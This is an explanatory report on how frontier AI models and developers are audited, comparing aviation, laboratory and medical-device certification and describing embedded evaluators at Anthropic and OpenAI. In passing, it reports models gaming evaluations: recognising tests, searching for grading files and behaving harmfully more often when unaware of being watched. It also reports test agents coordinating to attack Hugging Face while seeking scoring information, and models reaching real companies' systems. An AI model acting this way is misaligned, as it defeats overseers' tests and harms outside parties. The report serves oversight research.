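How long a certificate lasts depends only partly on whether it covers a product or a service. Airlines and laboratories both provide services, but an airline's certificate has no end date, while a laboratory must renew its certificate every two years. The FAA monitors airlines continuously, whereas inspectors normally visit even laboratories that do complex tests only once every two years. A long approval can be reasonable if someone keeps checking the holder and can withdraw the approval quickly.

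### Model, service and developer

Frontier AI needs separate checks of the model, the software around it and the company that runs it, because the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on the other two.

The model, meaning the file of weights, is AI's closest equivalent to an aircraft design. Copies of the file run with the same software have the same abilities, so an auditor who tests one copy also learns about the others.

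Most customers use the hosted service, which includes the model, the developer's instructions to it, the filters that block dangerous requests and the tools the model can use. The service also includes the staff and software that watch for misuse and close abusive accounts. The developer can change nearly all of these without altering the model's weights.

The organisation is the developer, which decides who can copy the weights, how its staff may use a model before release, and what happens when a safety team finds a problem just before a launch. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of this arrangement and draws a conclusion about the whole. They point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to customers.

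Calder, the invented company, shows how much the distinction can matter. In the earlier test, Larch with its safeguards on gave useful help with 2.4% of requests for assistance with a cyberattack. Suppose that Larch without safeguards would have helped with 40% of them, and that Calder's filter blocked 94% of those answers:

0.40 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.024, or 2.4%

Customers then complain that the filter blocks harmless questions. Calder loosens it, so that it blocks only 85% of the dangerous answers:

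0.40 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.06, or 6%

The service has raised the figure to 6%, above Calder's own 5% limit, though the model is unchanged. If a thief copies the weights, the filter no longer applies and the figure returns to 40%. That increase would come from a failure of the organisation's security.

| What is checked | Main question | What should trigger a new check | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
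| Model | What could it do without safeguards? | New training, or a new way of drawing out its abilities | Aircraft design; diagnostic kit |
| Hosted service | Do the safeguards and monitoring work in use? | A change to filters, tools or permitted users | Airline's operations specifications |
| Developer | Does the company control its models and act on warnings? | A serious incident, a change of leadership or a new internal use | Rail operator; laboratory; shipping company |

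A fixed expiry date would suit none of these checks well. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, new reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. A change to the filter would then end the finding about Larch's service the same day but leave the finding about its weights in place. A provisional certificate, like the FAA's, could add a 12-month deadline in case nobody notices that a condition has failed.

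Operations specifications are worth copying too. A licence for the hosted service could name the approved version of Larch, the filters Calder must run and the customers who may use its riskier tools. If a new kind of attack appeared, the authority could order Calder to withdraw one tool that day while the rest of the service kept running. Officials might act sooner if they had an option between shutting down the whole service and doing nothing.

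It may also be unclear who is running a service. For example, Calder might license Larch to a cloud company, which would run it on its own computers under its own brand. Airlines have a similar arrangement called a wet lease, in which one airline supplies another with an aircraft and crew. The FAA decides which airline has operational control based on factors such as crew training, maintenance, dispatch and scheduling, and records its decision in both airlines' specifications. For Larch, the authority could ask who sets the filters, who reads the misuse alerts and who can cut off a user. It could then record which company is responsible, because otherwise each might assume that the other was monitoring the service.

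If Calder publishes the weights, there may be no hosted service for the authority to inspect. Anyone who downloads Larch can remove its filters, so the authority would have to judge the model mainly by what it can do without them. In this respect, published weights are more like a test kit sold in a shop than a testing service.

A model that stays on Calder's own servers is more like a laboratory-developed test, because its maker builds and uses it without selling copies. Calder could argue that it provides a service and that a law on unsafe products doesn't apply. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025), in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, expect the Texas ruling to open the way for challenges to the FDA's regulation of other services as devices. The ruling interpreted the statute and set no constitutional limit, so Congress could avoid the problem for AI by writing a law that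 covers a model whether the developer sells it, hosts it or uses it only internally.

### Reversing the aviation pattern

Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors check how AI companies run themselves, while government tests the most dangerous models. This looks like the reverse of how aviation divides the work. Some US policy in 2026 leans toward a similar division, as President Trump backs voluntary outside audits and CAISI tests models before their release.

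Other proposals reverse the pattern less clearly. Thomas's FINRA-like body would both design the tests for models and audit developers, as a classification society covers both the ship and the company. California's independent verification organisations might also assess both models and developers. The FAA still signs every type certificate, so the reversal mostly concerns who gathers and judges the evidence.

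Private checking of products works best when the design is fixed and the standard is settled. A model's weights are fixed once training ends, but there is no settled standard for deciding whether its ability to attack computers or help make a pathogen is acceptable. Testers may also need secret information about weapons, whereas private firms already routinely check companies' passwords and records. The reasoning that gives notified bodies a large role in checking trains can therefore support giving private auditors a larger role in checking AI companies than in checking their most dangerous models.

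Medical testing also shows that the reversed arrangement can operate on a large scale, but there CMS approves the private accreditors, issues the certificates and rechecks some of the laboratories. A voluntary audit of an AI company has none of these public controls unless a law adds them.

Rechecking a sample would also work badly with so few companies. If the government revisited 5% of 10,000 accredited laboratories, it would make 500 visits and learn a good deal about each accreditor. With six frontier developers, the number Stein and colleagues assume when calculating market concentration, 5% is 0.3 of a visit. The government would have to look at all six, perhaps by repeating a few parts of every private audit. It could probably afford to do so, which weakens the argument that officials need private auditors to handle the amount of work.

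The strongest reason for caution is that much of the danger comes from the company's conduct before release. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents attacked real websites while companies were still testing the agents. A government review just before public launch would have come too late. To prevent such an attack, someone has to check how the developer isolates its experiments, who watches them and who can stop them. Private auditors would have to do this without being able to rule out that the company was deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two infeasible at present. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception.

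The case for the reversal is therefore much stronger for routine organisational checks than for a developer's internal use of its most capable models. For internal use, the NRC's resident inspectors are a closer match than an annual visit from a firm the company hired, though Davis-Besse shows that on-site inspectors can still miss a serious problem. A government with staff inside Calder could leave the password audit to a private firm and have its staff watch the experiments.

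Someone must also check that the model in service is the one that was approved. A government laboratory could approve one version of Larch while Calder serves another, and an auditor who looked only at Calder's written procedures might never notice. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, would show whether the weights on Calder's servers match the ones the laboratory tested. The auditor would need access to the servers to compute it, and the laboratory would have to share the hash of the weights it tested. An airline's operations specifications make the same link more simply, by listing the serial number of every aircraft the airline may fly.

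## How private evaluators test frontier AI companies today

Outside evaluators usually test a frontier model shortly before its release. Some have had less than a week to do it, and others more than 20 business days. Most use an API, a connection through which their software sends inputs to the model and collects its outputs. This is called black-box access, and it is what Calder gave the firm it hired to test Larch.

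In September 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, examined whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up the company's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had API access for 10 business days and gave the model five tasks, including one based on a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). It did not check whether Anthropic was complying with its own safety thresholds, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model reliably does what its developer intends. The published summary is therefore not a general finding that Opus 5.5 was safe.

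METR drafted that summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI had more control under an earlier arrangement with METR. In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, and it ran experiments to see how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it further for harmful purposes. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI provided guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

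Such terms do not necessarily make an evaluator lenient. METR reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few respondents and badly framed questions.

Results from different evaluators are hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, reported that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that these organisations designed their studies differently because the field had no technical standards. If one firm passes Larch and another fails a competitor's model, the difference may come from the tests rather than the models.

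### What a test of the finished model misses

Testing a model just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. An outside firm running similar tests would probably have missed these failures too.

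Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for the file that would grade them. Models covertly behaved in harmful ways more often when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less often when researchers added it.

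This could undermine Calder's result. Suppose that Larch refuses every request it recognises as a test. The share of requests that get useful help is then the true rate multiplied by the share that Larch fails to recognise. The figure of 12 in 500, or 2.4%, fits a model that recognises few tests and one that recognises most of them:

0.03 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.024

0.12 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.024

Larch would help real criminals with 3% of their requests in one case and 12% in the other. The testers could not tell from the answers alone which case applied.

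Apollo Research wants white-box access, and it wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models. They would look for signs that training had encouraged scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training far better than any outsider, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, so one evaluator could gather specialists to work with several developers. The outsiders would read sensitive records and publish only their conclusion. Apollo is an obvious candidate for this work and has an interest in promoting it, but OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports the argument.

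### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Readers need this because two auditors might both report finding no serious problems when one spent ten days with an API and the other spent a year inside the company. The level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so a company could do badly in a very thorough audit.

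| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves, if that information is accurate | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some trust still necessary | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
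| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with evidence from across the company's systems and procedures | A stronger finding about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty as well | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, Calder's testing firm could report its 12 answers in 500, but it would have to assume that Calder had given it the same version of Larch that customers would use. At AAL-2, it might also read Calder's internal test results and ask the safety team whether managers had overruled it. At AAL-3, an auditor might compare those records with data from Calder's computers. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out possibilities such as a second model that Calder was training in secret.

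Giving auditors more access creates a risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise information that is too sensitive even for them to read. The auditors would then depend on the accuracy of the summary, a problem that arose in the summer of 2026.

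### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR published the results on 26 August as a "brief independent investigation". The team had little time but still learned things that no API test could have revealed. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be seeking information about how the test was scored more than the answers themselves.

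Even if the three people had spent eight hours a day for six days only on reading, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' analyses often left out key details, were wrong or sounded too confident. Such errors matter more for a conclusion about motive, which depends on reading the messages well, than for a count of messages, which someone can repeat.

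The team was studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Whether OpenAI's managers had ignored warnings or had similar problems in other tests is a separate question. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A short investigation of one attack cannot establish whether the other 79 incidents also showed a loss of control.

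### When an outside test does the damage

In 2026, AI models also reached real companies' systems during tests involving Irregular, a private vendor that evaluates models' hacking abilities. Hacking tests give a model tools and a target, so a mistake in the set-up can harm businesses that never agreed to take part.

A laboratory that measures a model's abilities well may still contain the model poorly. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 concerns whether a laboratory's results are valid, so a developer needs to check containment separately. A laboratory also needs to protect secrets, which is a separate skill. METR (2026), for example, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only certain staff may see. Those rules help prevent leaks, but they would not stop a model from attacking an outside network.

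Before Calder hires a vendor for a hacking test, it should therefore require three things:

- Someone other than the test's designer confirms that Larch has no route to real networks.
- Staff watch the test as it runs and have the power to stop it.
- Calder and the vendor agree in advance who will warn any company that Larch reaches.

If the vendor designs a practice network and Calder runs Larch on its own servers, each firm may assume that the other has checked the connection to the internet. The contract should name the firm responsible for this check, much as the FAA records which airline has operational control of a leased aircraft.

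If Larch attacks a company, Calder should be liable to that company whatever its contract with the vendor says, because Calder chose the vendor and controls the model. Calder should then recover money from the vendor if the vendor was careless. If developers were not liable, they could move their most dangerous experiments to a small firm that could not pay for the damage. Calder may also struggle to replace a careless vendor, because few organisations can do this work.

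### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work temporarily inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. He promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

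Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and neither description specifies how much the outsiders will see. A developer could plausibly satisfy it with a brief test that fell far short of Altman's promise.

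More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations tried to fill in the details in an open letter on 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and people who work for evaluators. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the developer and keep full editorial control.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report their disagreements.
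- Evaluators can disclose their methods, access and terms, speak to the company's board without a filter, and publish after a time-limited redaction process.
- The developer does not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and they have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

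The time limit would stop a company from holding up a report indefinitely. But the signatories let developers redact intellectual property, which could include most evidence about how a company trains its models. They also say embedding should add to public transparency and broader access for researchers, not replace them.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to a Reuters story in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may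 also work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter. It encourages its staff to treat the six like colleagues working on alignment risks. Other METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic cannot see the team's work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the missing text. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on.

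Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has also created an intermediate tier, in which evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to a venture together. This financial tie makes Accenture a very different kind of outsider from METR.

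Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the same comparison to criticize Anthropic's arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that just keeping up with the internal documents would take most of their time, whereas large banks get whole teams of examiners. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, without the public authority that bank examiners have.

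### How redaction affected a long assessment

METR had already been working at Anthropic on a different project, from 12 August to 29 October. It reviewed data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

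Anthropic's employees had given a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outsider who saw only the polls could have greatly overestimated the speedup.

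Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

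His argument is serious, but it does not apply to every reader. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A public body with suitable security could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed about an early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. METR could publish that opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

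McCandlish says this assessment began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. Its redactions therefore don't show how the October terms work in practice, though Anthropic will presumably still worry about helping competitors.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research laboratory that tests AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The table draws on OpenAI's and Apollo's statements, which the AI newsletter thezvi quotes at length, and on press reports.

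| Evaluator | Task | Length and staff | Access | Contact with employees | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, six people | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring systems | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
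| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase limited to that run | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | The listed access covers models and records | Publishes after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Approved researchers | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
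| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Interpretability researchers in a continuing collaboration | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Publishes findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo's work covers much of what pre-release tests miss. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

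The most awkward of Apollo's terms bars it from publishing what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored an alarm, and Apollo doesn't have access to the alarm records. Apollo then needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

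METR will set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR proposed in October. Goodfire's project is hardly an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. The project may well make the models safer, but if OpenAI controls the work, it is a first-party check in ISO's terms.

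Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

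Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. The lists of approved staff and the missing Slack access support the researchers' complaint, though former employees may hold a grudge. They were ostensibly fired for improperly sharing information while collaborating with outsiders, which could make the remaining staff more cautious about talking to evaluators.

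OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, Boise State Public Radio reports. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

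No binding standard exists, although California plans to require embedding by law. However, the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already accepted terms much closer to them than OpenAI's. OpenAI does better than Anthropic on one condition, because it is admitting four organisations with different skills at once. Its narrow scopes may suit a question that OpenAI already knows to ask, such as whether its alignment tests are any good. They are much less suitable for finding problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement, such as the failures during OpenAI's internal use in 2026.

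## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outsiders who now examine them, and either company could choose someone else next time. An evaluator who wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks for it. The conflict is worst when the audited company also pays the fee, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and economists tested a remedy in one of them.

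### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an auditor finds a fault and has to decide whether to report it. If money is all that matters, leaving the fault out pays when:

*q* × *F* > *d* × *P*

*F* is the profit the auditor expects from future work for the client, and *q* is the chance that the auditor would lose that work by reporting honestly. *P* is the auditor's total loss if someone exposed the omission, including damages, fines and lost business from other clients. *d* is the chance of exposure.

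The figures in this example are assumed. Calder's testing firm expects $3 million of profit from later contracts and thinks a bad report on Larch has a 60% chance of losing them. Exposure would cost the firm $10 million, but the chance of exposure is only 5%. The table shows how each reform changes the firm's position.

| Arrangement | Profit at risk from honesty | Expected penalty for leniency | Net gain from leniency |
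|---|---|---|---|
| Calder chooses and pays | 60% × $3m = $1.8m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | $1.3m |
| A fund pays, but Calder still chooses | 60% × $3m = $1.8m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | $1.3m |
| Rotation allows only one more contract | 60% × $1m = $0.6m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | $0.1m |
| A public body chooses | 5% × $3m = $0.15m | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | −$0.35m |
| Calder chooses, with random re-checks | 60% × $3m = $1.8m | 20.2% × $10m = $2.02m | −$0.22m |

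In the last row, a second tester re-checks 20% of audits and catches 80% of the omissions in them, which adds a 16% chance of exposure to the existing 5%:

1 − (0.84 × 0.95) = 0.202

A small firm can't lose more than it has, so raising the penalty may not deter it, even though this looks like the cheapest reform. If the testing firm is worth only $4 million, the expected penalty with re-checks is about $0.8 million, which makes leniency profitable again.

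The calculation leaves out unconscious bias and professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest even when honesty would lose them money. A non-profit evaluator that charges nothing can still have a large *F*, because it needs companies to keep giving it access for its research.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator.

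The scheme already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones:

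- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

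Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Auditors who invent a reading have a reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes and a much lower one could look suspicious.

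Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, and auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

The same audit firms reported differently under the old and new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the whole trial, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the colleges' own reading from the auditor's, points the same way but is less certain because it uses far fewer readings. Most of the bias in Gujarat disappeared when the incentives changed, although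 earlier work by Max Bazerman and others, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the influence of the highest readings is limited.

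The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. It had used those penalties in the year before the trial, when it cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit of Larch would have much less effect on Calder if nobody could act on the result.

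### What the trial cannot separate

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central payment and re-checks separately, so they introduced all three together, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. They added pay for accuracy a year later. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped just as this pay began, which suggests it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

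They also argue that each part depends on the others. If a fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, the plants can keep shopping for a lenient one. If plants choose the auditors and someone re-checks the work, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling may still fabricate the numbers. This is only reasoning, but the old rules support it somewhat, because they already included rotation and the threat of striking auditors off, and neither had kept the auditors honest.

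The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Two features of the trial would be particularly hard to reproduce in AI. First, the colleges could take the same reading at the same chimney with the same method, whereas AI evaluators often use different tests because they have no common standard. Second, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Random assignment makes little difference if only one or two organisations can do the work, which may be the case when checking a training run for scheming.

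### The certifier that telephoned first

An auditor can also fail without lying. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. PIP chose and paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which acted as its notified body under EU law and approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before they came. The inspectors never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

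A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But it had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a product might not comply. The court left compensation mostly to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable. In France, a Paris appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

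The PIP case suggests that certifiers have little incentive to look hard for fraud. A certifier that competes for clients gains little from an expensive search that the law doesn't require, and a client with something to hide won't ask for one. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on PIP to keep its fees. TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too.

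Calder could prepare for an audit even more easily than PIP did, so its auditor should be able to pick, without notice, which running copy of Larch to test.

### How much AI evaluators depend on developers

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the lack of uniform rules leaves evaluators in a "lopsided power dynamic" with developers. Even when a company chooses its assessors well, as OpenAI did with its four according to the newsletter thezvi, the assessors still know that the company chose them.

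Anthropic's policy for new evaluators shows that an evaluator can depend on a company without being paid by it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship with it. Evaluators that have worked with it before decide for themselves what to publish. A new evaluator that expects to gain this freedom later if the relationship goes well might hesitate to publish a damning first report.

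The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, proposed rules for these conflicts in an open letter in September 2026. It asked that no AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it an amount that depends on its findings. Credit rating agencies agreed to something similar with New York's attorney general in 2008, when they began to take payment upfront. These bans are worth having, but an auditor on a fixed fee can still lose its next contract over a bad report.

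The Forum's more detailed rules are in AEF-1, a standard and checklist it published in December 2025. AEF-1 requires that the developer not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

The evaluators are writing rules for themselves. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum and is also one of OpenAI's assessors. Professions often start this way, and evaluators know where the pressure comes from. But they also have an interest in rules that their own staff and donors can pass.

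### Bak-Coleman's criticism

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), by the computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman, is the best-developed criticism of the Forum. It traces who funds the Forum's members and where their staff have worked. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund many of the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks people would, just as they would distrust an oil-industry charity that funded inspectors of oil companies.

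These ties give the evaluators conflicts of interest, but do not prove that any findings have changed as a result. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence more than once. Many of the donors fund this work because they think AI is dangerous, so their influence, if any, could make reports either more alarming or more lenient. Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public can trust the evaluators, and bias in either direction would damage that trust.

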